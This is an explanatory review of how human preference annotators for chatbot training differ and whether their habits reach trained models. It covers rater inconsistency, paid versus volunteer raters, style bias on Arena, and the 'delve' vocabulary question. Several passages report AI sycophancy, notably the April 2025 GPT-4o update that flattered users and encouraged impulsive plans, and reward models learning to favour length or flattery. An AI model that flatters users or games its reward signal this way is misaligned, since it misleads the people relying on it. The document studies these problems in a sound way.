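### Is it just inattention?

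Ghafouri and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that inattention explains why a person scored a greeting 10, 50 and 100. Such inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks and judge clear cases consistently. They also depend on the wording and the subject, whereas random clicking should affect everything equally.

PluriHarms gives this reply some support. Only 5% of people gave scores more than 30 points apart to two harmless questions about executives at Goldman Sachs, compared with 24.2% for the two reactor prompts. If people had been clicking at random, the 5% figure should have been much higher. But attention can vary with the material, and a tired person who easily sees that a question about someone's degree is harmless may still skim a technical request about boron.

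The reply is less convincing for PRISM, because a person can pass an attention check and still not judge a greeting carefully. Four of the published PRISM examples include a score of exactly 50, which may mean that people left the slider in the middle. Inattention and non-attitudes are hard to separate in such cases, because someone with no opinion about a response has little reason to think about it.

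### Fatigue and drift

Inconsistency is different from drift, a lasting shift in someone's preferences caused by judging many items. An inconsistent annotator may choose differently each time without moving in any particular direction. A tired annotator may move in one direction but recover after a rest. Suppose three annotators all choose the longer answer in half of their first comparisons:

| | Early in the job | After many comparisons | After a week's rest |
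|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistency only | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Fatigue | 50% | 40% | 50% |
| Drift | 50% | 40% | 40% |

Fatigue may have affected the labels in the experiment by Kern and colleagues. Some people labelled all their tweets for either hate speech or offensive language, then went through them again for the other. Each label was less common when it came second. For offensive language, the share was 59.0% when it came first and 54.4% when it came second. Models also predicted the second-round offensive-language labels less accurately, and the researchers suggest fatigue as a possible reason. But they found no similar drop in accuracy for hate speech, and having just judged the same tweets for hate speech could also have changed what people considered offensive.

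None of this establishes that preferences drift, because nobody labelled again after a rest. Each person also labelled at most 50 tweets, while Anthropic's regular annotators averaged thousands of comparisons each. The ultimatum game experiments come closer to showing drift, since people who had trained an AI kept rejecting low offers later. But they formed that habit because they believed they were training an AI, not because they had judged many answers.

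*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) offers the most direct discussion. It proposes that prolonged stress or exposure to distressing material could make annotators prefer answers that offer immediate emotional support and unconditional validation. It cites research on content moderators, who often see violent and abusive material, in support, but acknowledges that direct evidence about people who compare answers is limited.

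Their mathematics shows why such a shift would matter if it exists. Suppose that annotators normally choose the more comforting answer half the time, but that 20% of comparisons come from people under strain, who choose it 15 percentage points more often. The overall share becomes

0.50 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.53

and the score gap in the Bradley-Terry formula rises from 0 to log(0.53/0.47), or about 0.12. Collecting more labels under the same conditions would make the estimate of 53% more precise, but wouldn't bring it back to 50%. As with a guideline that everyone follows, agreement between annotators wouldn't reveal the shift.

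The 20% and the 15 points are illustrations. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present no data from annotators, so the drift they propose is a hypothesis. Their planned pilot study would measure emotional language in the answers of three versions of an open model. GPT-4o, not human annotators, supplied the preference ratings for the newly generated comparisons used to train that model. The pilot could show whether their measures of emotional style work, but not whether judging distressing conversations changes annotators' preferences. They acknowledge this and note that a direct test would need vendors' records of what each annotator saw and chose over time.

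### How to measure an interface effect

A developer could check how consistent its annotators are by giving them some items more than once. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that 5–8% of an annotator's items should be repeats, with at least 20 other items in between so that people don't remember their answers. Each annotator needs about 15 to 20 repeats for a reliable estimate. In their example, 500 repeats at 50 cents each add $250 to a $5,000 project.

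Repeats have to be exact to measure ordinary inconsistency. Reworded items measure sensitivity to language, but the rewording must keep the question's meaning. Replacing "helpful" with "assists the user effectively" probably keeps it, but replacing "accurate" with "accurate and complete" adds a second requirement, so a different judgement would be reasonable.

To measure the effect of an interface, researchers should combine both kinds of item with random assignment:

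1. Everyone compares the same preference pairs on the usual screen. Each person sees them in a different random order, with the left and right positions also random.
2. A week later, the researchers randomly divide the annotators into three groups. One repeats the task unchanged, another gets a new screen with the same wording, and the third gets the usual screen with a reworded question.
3. The researchers compare how often people in each group make the same choice as before.

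Suppose people repeat their choice 80% of the time when nothing changes and 72% of the time on a new screen. On the new screen, 28% of choices change: ordinary inconsistency accounts for 20 percentage points and the screen for the other 8. An 80% chance of detecting this difference would require about 440 independent judgements per group. If each person judges 20 repeats and one person's judgements have a modest correlation of 0.1, it would require about 65 people per group.

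The researchers should also check which way the choices change. A new interface might barely affect how often annotators repeat their earlier choices, but shift most of the choices that do change towards longer answers, which would teach the reward model to favour length. The same design works for time limits if the researchers randomly assign annotators either two minutes or ten.

Testing for drift takes longer. Annotators would judge a fixed set of pairs before starting a job, after several thousand comparisons, and again after a few weeks' rest. A similar group would judge the same set on the same dates but do no annotation in between, because people's preferences may also change for reasons unrelated to the work.

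## Do unpaid raters prefer different answers from paid ones?

Arena's visitors and InstructGPT's annotators were different kinds of people, and they judged answers from different models to different questions. Only the annotators received written guidelines. If the two groups disagree about what makes a good answer, pay or any of these other differences could be the reason.

It is especially easy to confuse the effect of pay with the effect of having written the prompt, although all four combinations exist:

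| | Mostly judge answers to their own prompts | Mostly judge answers to other people's prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Paid | PRISM; Anthropic's 2022 dataset | InstructGPT; NVIDIA's dataset |
| Unpaid | Arena; Pick-a-Pic | OpenAssistant |

No project has collected data for all four cells using the same prompts and models. *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage* (Gu, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports, from more than 100,000 comparisons, that people in different professions prefer different models. A paid workforce with many lawyers might therefore disagree with a volunteer crowd of programmers even if pay had no effect on their answers.

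### Looking for planets

The cleanest comparison of volunteers and paid workers comes from astronomy. In the Planet Hunters project, volunteers study graphs of a star's brightness and draw a box around any dip that looks like a planet passing in front of the star and blocking some of its light. *Volunteering vs. Work for Pay* (Mao, Kamar and colleagues, 2013) gave graphs that volunteers had already examined, including some with artificial dips, to 356 Mechanical Turk workers. The workers were randomly assigned to one of three kinds of pay, with rates meant to yield about $4.80 an hour.

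| | Boxes drawn per graph | Share of boxes that were correct | Share of dips found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | 1.25 | 65.6% | 51.8% |
| Paid per box | 1.90 | 63.5% | 48.5% |
| Paid per graph | 1.38 | 66.0% | 45.4% |
| Paid per minute | 1.35 | 71.3% | 49.7% |

The volunteers found slightly more dips than any paid group, but workers paid by the minute made fewer false identifications. The three paid groups differed from one another about as much as they differed from the volunteers, so knowing only that workers were paid doesn't help much in predicting their answers.

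Workers paid per box drew 41% more boxes than those paid per minute, although both groups earned the same hourly wage. Mao and colleagues had suspected that someone paid per box might "see" more planets in an ambiguous graph without meaning to cheat. A vendor that paid annotators a bonus for every harmful answer they reported could also expect more reports. Paying a fixed amount per preference pair doesn't create this particular incentive, because either choice earns the same.

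The comparison with volunteers is weaker than the one among the paid groups, because nobody was randomly assigned to volunteer. The volunteers used a different interface and tutorial, and some were dedicated amateur astronomers, whose experience may explain why the volunteers' accuracy fell less on the hardest graphs. The task also had right answers, so the results can't show whether volunteers have different preferences from paid raters.

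### Voters and graduate students

Arena's researchers made a similar comparison for chatbot answers by asking graduate students to check visitors' votes. The students preferred the same model as the visitors, but by a wider margin. The table shows how often each group chose GPT-4 Turbo over its opponent, with 160 contests per row.

| Opponent | Visitors | Student 1 | Student 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
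| Llama 2 | 81.2% | 89.4% | 86.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.3% | 82.5% | 89.4% |

The students agreed with each other more often than with the visitors. Chiang and colleagues attribute this mostly to visitors' mistakes. But the gap varied from about 15 percentage points in the contests with Llama 2 to only about one point in those with GPT-3.5 Turbo.

The students also hadn't written the prompts and had instructions to check facts, so any effect of pay is mixed in with these differences.

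### Two newer rankings

Two companies have since built rivals to Arena. Prolific, which sells researchers access to paid participants, runs HUMAINE, and Scale AI, which sells annotation, runs SEAL Showdown. Both fairly criticise Arena for relying on enthusiasts, but the criticism also promotes their own participants.

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes HUMAINE, which paid 23,404 people in the United States and Britain £9 an hour to compare 28 models. Participants chose their own topics and sent each message to two anonymous models at once. After at least three messages, they picked an overall winner and judged four separate qualities. An AI model checked for lazy messages, such as single words, and participants who received three warnings had to leave. The model didn't compare their preferences with approved answers.

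Showdown's voters are unpaid, but they come from Scale's paid workforce. *Introducing SEAL Showdown* (Gu, 2025) explains that contributors to Scale's Outlier platform get free use of a chat app with many leading models. The app occasionally asks them to compare two answers during their own conversations, and they can refuse. A Scale product manager told Bloomberg that contributors see the free access as a perk (*Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena*, 2025). Scale calls the rankings representative, yet 56.6% of the voters have an advanced or professional degree, according to Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025).

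Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first both among HUMAINE's paid participants and in Showdown's unadjusted scores. Showdown then adjusts its scores for the length, formatting and loading time of answers, which HUMAINE's method does not do. After that adjustment, Gemini was fourth in Showdown's first published ranking, behind OpenAI's GPT-5 Chat and several versions of Claude. Both projects also found that Gemini did better among older people.

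This is some evidence that paid participants can stand in for unpaid users, at least when they write their own prompts and have no guidelines. But it covers only one model and one pattern, and the two projects tested different sets of models. Within HUMAINE, age made more difference than any effect of pay visible in these comparisons. One Mistral model ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those 55 and over. In Britain, it fell from second to tenth.

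Scale also tested more directly whether the setting matters. Showdown's voters had ranked the reasoning version of GPT-5 surprisingly low, and Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* describes a follow-up in which annotators wrote prompts to compare it with 12 other models. GPT-5 lost most of its contests against 11 of them and won about 35% overall. (The post reports 846 comparisons, but its counts for the separate opponents add up to 918.) GPT-5 therefore did poorly with people assigned to evaluate it, as it had with people using it for their own tasks. The prompts were different, and Scale doesn't report how it recruited or paid the annotators, so this test can't isolate the effect of pay either.

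### Judging answers to one's own question

Scale's follow-up can't show whether people who write prompts prefer different answers from strangers, because people in both of its settings wrote their own prompts. The check of Arena's votes comes closest to testing this, since students judged the same answers as the people who wrote the prompts, but the students also had more time and were told to look things up. The outsiders who tried to predict choices in Pick-a-Pic were instead at a disadvantage, because nobody could tell them what the prompt's writer had wanted.

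Schulman worries that prompt authors reward answers that agree with them. Suppose someone writes, "I'm leaving my job to sell candles. Is my plan ready?" One answer praises the plan, and the other points out that it leaves out rent. The author may prefer the praise because it is pleasant to read, while a stranger has nothing to gain from it. But the author may also know that a relative is lending them a shop, which would make the criticism less useful.

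Researchers could separate these explanations by asking authors, before they see any answers, to write down their circumstances and what they want from an answer. Only some of the strangers would get this note. If those strangers choose the same answers as the author, the author's advantage was information. If they still prefer the criticism, flattery becomes a more likely explanation.

Lambert points out that a conversation with several turns can't easily continue if a stranger has to choose each answer before the author can reply. A developer can let the author carry on and have a stranger judge the conversation afterwards, as OpenAI's contractors do in Project Lily. But the author's choices still shape the later turns, because the conversation usually continues from the answer they picked.

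### The flattering version of GPT-4o

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on Friday 25 April 2025. By Sunday it could see that the model was behaving badly, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. The updated model flattered people, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says it also encouraged their anger, doubts and impulsive plans.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, and this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an early assessment, the company said it believes that this and other changes, including ones to the model's memory, together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It hasn't published a comparison with the same update trained without the ratings signal, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery came from users' ratings.

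A simple calculation shows how an extra signal could do this. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.3 and 0.9. If the ratings have weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the totals are

honest: 1.0 − 0.7w
flattering: 0.6 + 0.3w

The flattering answer scores higher when w is above 0.4. Below that, the ratings still favor it, but the main signal outweighs them. OpenAI hasn't published its actual weights.

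Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the new model "felt" slightly off. The automated tests looked good, though, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reaction than to the testers' concerns, and later called this the wrong decision.

Whether paid annotators would have prevented the sycophancy may depend on their instructions. Annotators paid to pick whichever answer they liked might have made the same choice as the users, but those with Project Lily's criteria would have had a reason to mark flattery down. The expert testers, who were doing a job, did notice something, although they weren't specifically looking for sycophancy. It probably helped that they knew OpenAI's rules for the model, which discourage flattery, and had spent a lot of time with it.

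Even these raters might have underestimated the sycophancy if they saw one reply at a time, because a single compliment can seem harmless. Flattery becomes a problem when the chatbot praises everything. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

### Style on Arena

Arena's voters also reward qualities that many of them might not defend. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, estimated the effect of style by adding it to the Bradley-Terry formula. With length as the only style feature, the probability that model A beats model B becomes

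P(A over B) = sigmoid(strength_A − strength_B + g × d)

where d is the difference between the answers' lengths divided by their total length, and g measures how much voters care about it. Dividing by the total makes 20 extra words count for more in a short answer. For answers of 520 and 500 words, d is about 0.02, but for 40 and 20 words it is 0.33.

Length mattered more than headings, bold text or lists. After the researchers adjusted for all four, GPT-4o-mini fell below most of the leading models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. A later Arena analysis also adjusted for emojis and tone, and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 was among the models that dropped. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, perhaps because some visitors ask chatbots to insult them.

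These adjustments can't establish that voters are being superficial, because a longer answer may contain a useful explanation, and the formula would then count part of its quality as style. The researchers acknowledge this and say that randomised trials would be needed to settle the question.

Paid raters still seem to be swayed by style. *Style Over Substance* (2025) reports that evaluators rated answers with factual errors more favourably than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Having the crowd judge several qualities separately, instead of giving one overall verdict, didn't significantly improve its evaluations. Scale's unpaid voters have similar tastes to Arena's. An answer 2,000 tokens longer than its rival (a token is a word or part of one) won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. By the time of Scale's GPT-5 post, Gemini 2.5 Pro was tied for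 first without the style adjustment and twelfth with it.

Time and instructions seem more likely than pay to explain the difference in preferences, since the students who had to check facts appear to have caught errors that Arena's voters missed. A paid annotator with a five-minute limit might also miss those errors.

### Selective testing on Arena

Arena's other main weakness, the private testing of unreleased models, has little to do with what voters prefer. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4. Several of the paper's authors work for Cohere, whose models compete on Arena.

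If a developer tests many versions and releases the one with the highest score, some of that score will be due to luck. To demonstrate this, the researchers submitted the same model to Arena twice under different names. The two copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Arena correctly replied that the margins of error overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise, but a developer who can choose between two noisy scores will choose the higher one.

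The two sides disagree more about the size of the advantage. The researchers' simulation suggested a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions, though elsewhere the paper gives about 50 points for 20 versions. Arena objected that the simulation's result depended on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary. Arena estimates the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says it disappears as new votes come in.

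By a rough calculation, the gain from luck alone falls between these figures. The scores of the two identical models had margins of error of about 21 points either way. If these are 95% margins, the highest-scoring of 27 equally good versions would score about 21 points too high on average. More votes would shrink this excess. If the versions really differ, choosing the one voters like best also brings a gain that new votes won't remove. Arena considers this gain a benefit of testing, but it benefits users only if they share the voters' tastes.

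Arena promised to mark some scores as provisional until a released model had collected 2,000 new votes. The programmer Simon Willison complained that Arena's public response avoided the main issue, which was that companies could publish only their best result.

A paid panel would have the same problem under the same rules. At HUMAINE's rate of £9 an hour, with about 15 minutes for each comparison, 3,000 judgements on each of 27 versions would cost around £180,000, too little to deter Meta. Publishing every result would help whether or not the voters were paid. Scale ranks only publicly available models and has a policy of keeping each score up for at least 30 days, so a developer can't quickly withdraw a bad score.

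### When judgements made at work predict what users want

Paid judgements seem to predict users' immediate preferences reasonably well when the models differ clearly and the annotators resemble the users. HUMAINE and Showdown agreed about Gemini before the style adjustment, and GPT-5 did badly in both of Scale's settings. The prediction should be less reliable if the annotators are much younger than the users, or if the best answer depends on something only the prompt's author knows.

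An annotator who disagrees with users' initial choices may better predict what they would want on reflection. Suppose that in 20 of 100 pairs of answers, users choose one with a serious factual error because they don't notice it. A paid annotator notices 15 of these errors and otherwise chooses as the users do. The annotator agrees with the users' original choices on 85 pairs, but would agree with them on 95 if they learned of the errors and changed their minds.

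This advantage depends on annotators having enough time and knowledge to find the errors, and on guidelines that reward what users would later value. A rule against flattery may do that, since OpenAI's users were probably better off without the April update. A rule that protects the company from embarrassment might not, and if annotators followed it faithfully, their ratings would move further from what users want, both now and later.

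Some qualities are hard to judge in either setting. HUMAINE's participants declared a tie 65% of the time on trust, ethics and safety, compared with 10% when choosing an overall winner. Petrova and colleagues suggest that the models may have been equally safe, or that ordinary conversations rarely test safety. People can therefore be confident about which chatbot they prefer without learning much about whether it is safe. None of these projects asked people to reassess an answer after they had acted on it.

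### The same pairs for everyone

The missing experiment would give the same preference pairs to paid, volunteer and consumer annotators. Researchers can randomly assign the pairs but not people's willingness to volunteer, so they could invite everyone from one large pool to work unpaid. They would randomly choose half of those who agreed to receive pay after all, then offer pay to those who had refused. Everyone would use the same screen, without guidelines or gold questions.

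The pairs of answers would come from people using a chatbot for their own tasks. With the users' permission, the researchers would remove personal details and pass the pairs on. Each user would judge their own pair during the conversation and, separately, a pair from someone else. The table gives invented results for how often each group might choose the more flattering answer.

| Group | Chose the more flattering answer |
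|---|---|
| Volunteers who stayed unpaid | 56% |
| Volunteers who received pay | 54% |
| People who took part only for pay | 47% |
| Users judging someone else's pair | 55% |
| Users judging their own pair | 65% |

In this example, pay lowers the share by two percentage points, from 56% to 54%. The seven-point gap between the two paid groups comes from differences in who was willing to take part. Users choose flattery ten points more often when it is addressed to them. A simple comparison of the paid recruits with users judging their own pairs would have shown an 18-point difference, which would have been easy to mistake for the effect of pay.

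The researchers would need about 9,700 independent judgements in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as 56% versus 54%. They could also test whether supervision matters more than pay by giving guidelines and gold questions to a random half of each group.

A few weeks later, the researchers would show users their own pairs again, with any factual errors marked, and ask which answer they now wished they had received. The group whose original choices best matched these later ones would be the best guide to what users want on reflection, and that group might not be the users.

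## Do differences between annotators reach the trained model?

Two groups of annotators can disagree about many preference pairs and still produce nearly the same model. A reward model learns from all its labels together, so random disagreements largely cancel out. Systematic disagreements remain in the reward model, and reinforcement learning can magnify them.

### Random and one-sided errors

Suppose 55% of the labels favour answer A over a longer answer, B. If coin flips replace 10% of the labels, A's share becomes 0.90 × 55% + 0.10 × 50% = 54.5%. If that 10% always favours the longer answer instead, A's share falls to 0.90 × 55% = 49.5%, and the reward model learns to prefer B.

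The effect on the language model also depends on how strongly the developer trains it. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the ideal result of reinforcement learning. It multiplies the starting model's probability of writing each answer by e^(βr), then rescales the results to add up to 1. Here r is the answer's reward, and β is larger when the penalty for drifting from the starting model is weaker. This multiplies the odds of writing A rather than B by e^(β × reward gap). The table uses a β of 10.

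| Labels | A's share | Reward gap (A minus B) | Odds of writing A rather than B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sincere | 55.0% | 0.20 | Multiplied by 7.4 |
| 10% coin flips | 54.5% | 0.18 | Multiplied by 6.1 |
| 10% automatic votes for B | 49.5% | −0.02 | Multiplied by 0.82 |

If a tenth of the labels are random, a developer can make up for it by collecting about 23% more labels. If half are random, the developer needs four times as many. But if some votes go to B automatically, collecting more labels only makes the developer more confident in the wrong result.

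Close preferences are the easiest to reverse. Votes that always go to the less popular answer overturn a 55% preference once they exceed 9.1% of the labels, but they must exceed 37.5% to overturn an 80% preference. Annotators' shared habits should therefore matter more for style and contested values than for mistakes that most people notice.

The harm an annotator's habit does can also depend on the interface. Always clicking the left-hand answer adds only random noise if the interface shuffles the answers. An annotator who always picks the longer answer, however, teaches the reward model to favor length, a rule it can apply to every prompt. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on a weak preference can be reasonable, but not training on variation that follows wording or presentation order. The 18.6% of harm verdicts that flipped in their analysis were labels, so they don't show how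 a trained model would behave.

Opposite habits also cancel out if they are equally common. A habit affects the model only if most of the workforce shares it, as with a regional way of writing.

### The word "delve"

The best-known claim of this kind is that annotators in countries such as Nigeria, where AI companies often hire them, may have passed their formal English on to ChatGPT. The journalist Alex Hern proposed this after an argument on social media in 2024 (summarised in Willison, 2024). The investor Paul Graham had suggested that "delve" was a sign of bad writing, and Nigerians objected because formal writing in Nigeria has a slightly different vocabulary. An essay quoted by ayjay (2025), in *Why Does A.I. Write Like … That?*, suggests instead that models picked up Nigerian usage from the internet text they trained on.

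Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, found that "delves" rose from 0.21 uses per million words in medical abstracts in 2020 to 14.38 in 2024. They identified 21 such words that ChatGPT overused, then looked for them in samples of English from different countries. No national variety used them especially often, which counts against both explanations. However, most of the samples had only about a million words, which may be too few to show differences in how often such rare words are used.

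In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), the same researchers tested whether annotators like this vocabulary. They compared two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2, one from before fine-tuning and preference training and one from after. They had both versions continue nearly 10,000 medical abstracts and noted which words the later version used more. They then picked 30 pairs of generated abstracts. The abstracts in each pair summarised the same study at about the same length, but one used many of these words and the other used few.

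Four hundred people from Prolific took part, 90% of them in Africa and the rest in Southeast Asia. The researchers excluded almost half for failing attention checks, rushing or finishing too few items. The remaining participants chose the abstract with more of the favoured words 52.4% of the time.

A preference this small could still matter. It corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.096, which would multiply the odds of the wordier style by 2.6 if β were 10 and by 47 if β were 40. That fits Juzek and Ward's argument that training turns slight preferences into conspicuous habits.

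However, the evidence for the preference is weaker than the paper suggests. The main test (p < 0.01) treats all 4,039 judgements as independent, although each person made up to 20. A second analysis allows for this, but it tests whether the share differs from zero instead of from one half. Its published figures imply a 95% range of about 49.3% to 55.5%, which includes 50%, meaning no preference.

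The results for individual words are mixed too. Llama used "nuanced" more than 80 times as often after the later training, but people chose the wordier abstract only 46.6% of the time when it contained the word. The experiment didn't test "delve", because the researchers had removed abstracts containing the most notorious words. In their 2024 study, 201 people in India tended to reject abstracts with "delve" in the first sentence, perhaps because they already associated the word with AI.

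The experiment also can't show whether region matters, because no Americans or Britons judged the same pairs. Juzek and Ward point out that the participants' age could explain the result, because most of the overused words were already spreading before ChatGPT. Another possibility is that people skimming an unfamiliar text take impressive words as a sign of quality, wherever they live.

In *Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models*, Chooi (2026) looked for a regional effect in finished models. Between Meta's releases of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, Scale AI closed its annotation platform Remotasks in Nigeria. Chooi counted pairs of neighbouring words in both models' answers and in samples of Nigerian and American English. Before post-training, the models were at a similar point between the two varieties. Post-training moved Llama 2 towards Nigerian English and Llama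 3.1 away from it. For example, Llama 2 came to write "it is" where an American might write "it's", which fits the formal register that Nigerian schools emphasise.

This is suggestive, but Chooi only infers that Meta used Nigerian annotators, from its likely use of Scale. Meta may also have changed its example answers or other parts of training between the two models. The comparison of language samples may have measured formality more than nationality, because the word pairs that marked out American English included "I was", "do you" and "and then", which are typical of conversation and stories. The result for "delve" is also the opposite of what Hern's theory would predict. It appeared in 12 of Llama 3.1's word pairs and seven of Llama 2's, in samples of similar size, though Chooi considers these numbers too small to be conclusive.

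### Opinions and values

In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues found that models trained with RLHF moved towards the views of liberal, richer and more educated Americans, and reflected those of older and religious people less, according to *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026). Those models are long out of date, and the finding doesn't establish whether the shift came from the annotators' opinions, their guidelines or other training data.

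Elle (2025), however, in *Reward Model Perspectives*, used seven public reward models to score every permitted answer to questions from American opinion surveys, then converted the scores into percentages. The models' answers were closest to those of people from the American South with less formal education. The models also ranked social groups in a similar order (average correlation 0.67), so something they have in common probably influences the result.

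Their annotators' opinions are only one possible explanation, because the study didn't measure them. The method could also explain the result, since a reward model that gave every answer nearly the same score would look most like whichever group was most evenly divided, whatever that group believed.

In *Value Imprint* (2024), Obi, Pant and colleagues labelled 6,501 items from Anthropic's 2022 preference dataset by the main human value involved. Information seeking accounted for 37%, wisdom and knowledge for 31%, and justice and rights for 3%. The researchers concluded that the data under-represents social and civic values.

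A reward model learns from the difference between chosen and rejected answers, though, and the values found in the two were almost the same. A classifier the researchers trained to label the whole dataset found information seeking in 31.7% of the chosen entries and 31.8% of the rejected ones, and justice and rights in 1.76% of both. One of the examples for justice and rights is a user asking how to buy a slave. The audit is therefore better evidence of what people discussed with the assistant than of which values they preferred.

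The classifier may also have missed real differences. It read at most 128 tokens of each entry, so in a long conversation it probably never reached the final reply, where the chosen and rejected versions differ. The choice of topics still matters, because Anthropic's annotators started the conversations themselves, and a reward model can't learn much about their views on justice if they rarely raise the subject.

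### What the model had already learned

A reward model's scores depend on the language model it was built from as well as on annotators' preferences. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, a reward model built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", while one built on Meta's Llama favored "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. Christian and colleagues traced the difference to the underlying language models, which already leaned the same way before they were trained as reward models.

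They then trained reward models of their own on identical labels. As training went on, the Gemma version gave higher scores to words such as "choice" and the Llama version to words such as "families", so the labels were making the two more alike. Their scores became close only after roughly 100,000 preference pairs, and a version built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both. This is good evidence that the effects of pretraining can persist through training on annotators' labels, at least for one-word answers about values. Few preference pairs involve such questions, so annotators may have more influence over the length or tone of an ordinary reply.

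Researchers attribute sycophancy to human preferences more often than any other trait. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested this explanation with three families of open models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. Before preference training, the models went through supervised fine-tuning, in which they learned to imitate example answers. On average, they were already about as sycophantic after that stage as they were at the end. Preference training raised the sycophancy score in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The models were trained on between 7 and 43 times as many example answers as preference examples.

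The study doesn't rule out that annotators contributed to sycophancy. In all three families, the chosen answers leaned further towards sycophancy than the rejected ones. Many of the example answers also came from larger models that had already been through preference training, so the new models could have picked up earlier annotators' preferences by imitating those answers. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't trace this. Their experiment also compares stages of training rather than groups of annotators, so it can't show how different annotators would have changed the results.

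Research on word choice has had similar results. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked 105 language models for one-word answers and found that they often agreed. In one open model, the share of answers matching the most common choice rose from 23% to 54% with supervised fine-tuning, partly because the model was learning to answer questions, and later preference training changed it little. *Not X, but When* (2026) found that commercial models use a stock Mandarin construction 2.4 to 8.7 times per 10,000 characters, compared with 0.9 in human writing. Ten of 12 smaller open models, a few of them preference-trained, used it less than 0.5 times. Preference training evidently doesn't always produce such habits, but the commercial companies' annotators are still one of several possible sources.

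### Fewer human comparisons

Developers now also get rewards from AI judges, written criteria and tasks that a program can check. The share of rewards that came from people in 2026 is unknown, but it varies widely between projects. The reward model in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) learned from 150,000 examples in which people had ranked three answers. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), written specifications for each prompt supplied the rewards, and people took part only in a small check afterwards, where they preferred the trained model in 50.7% of comparisons and the original in 8.7%. Human judgement is still in use, as OpenAI's Project Lily shows.

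Annotators' preferences can also pass through several models in turn. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) trained a large evaluator on about 21,000 comparisons based on human votes. The evaluator's labels were used to train smaller judges, which then chose between new answers during the training of other models. If the original voters had favoured long answers, that preference could have reached the final models without another person seeing it.

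People influence AI judges through the rules they write as well as the labels they give. If 100 annotators share the work equally, one who unusually favours thorough answers can affect at most 1% of the labels. But if that person writes "reward thorough answers" into an AI judge's criteria, the preference affects every judgement the AI makes using those criteria. Replacing annotators with written rules may therefore give fewer people much more influence each.

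Automatically checkable tasks leave the least room for anyone's taste, but a model trained on them can still have social habits. In Yang and colleagues' study, one model's tendency to agree with users' opinions rose most, by 11.7 percentage points, during its final training on checkable tasks, after preference training had ended.

### Matched models

To settle the question, researchers would need to train models on labels that differ only in who gave them or how they were given. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) came closest in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate answers to prompts about gender, then trained separate copies of seven models on equal numbers of ratings from different groups. Men rated the answers as 18% less toxic than women did. Models trained on women's ratings improved on toxicity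 by 3.4 percentage points more than those trained on men's. On emotional awareness, training on liberals' ratings gave a 5.0-point advantage over training on conservatives', and training on White participants' ratings gave a 4.7-point advantage over training on Black participants'.

Keeping raters' disagreements in the data reduced toxicity by about 53% more than taking a majority vote did. These results show that differences in labels can reach a model, but they don't isolate the effect of who gave the labels. Each participant rated only five of the 1,761 prompts and answers, and about three people rated each one, so the men and women were often judging different material.

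Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues varied annotators' training rather than their backgrounds. In their driving game, labels from people trained to apply the regret rule led to near-perfect driving more often than labels from untrained people. Labels from people trained to apply the partial return rule led to comparatively poor driving, even though those people had learned it. Teaching annotators to judge consistently can therefore make a model worse if the rule is bad.

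A test of the "delve" theory could combine these approaches:

1. Researchers recruit one group of Nigerian annotators and two of American annotators, all similar in age, education and experience. Every group labels the same preference pairs, with the same guidelines, pay and screen.
2. They train a separate copy of one language model on each group's labels, using the same settings, and repeat the training several times to measure chance variation.
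3. They give all the finished models new prompts, count the disputed words and contractions, and put survey questions to them.
4. They repeat everything with a language model from another company.

The second American group shows how much two models differ when their annotators come from the same population. If the Nigerian and American models differ no more than that, the annotators' region had no detectable effect. If the Nigerian models use "delve" more often than the American ones, whichever company's model the researchers start from, pretraining can't explain the difference. To test guidelines or time limits, the researchers would keep the population the same and change only the guidelines or only the time limit.

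Each group would need to provide about 6,800 independent judgements to detect a difference in labels as small as 52.4% against 50%. The researchers could then train more models, replacing 10%, 25% or 50% of one American group's labels with Nigerian ones, to find out how much of a workforce has to share a habit before it appears in the model's output.
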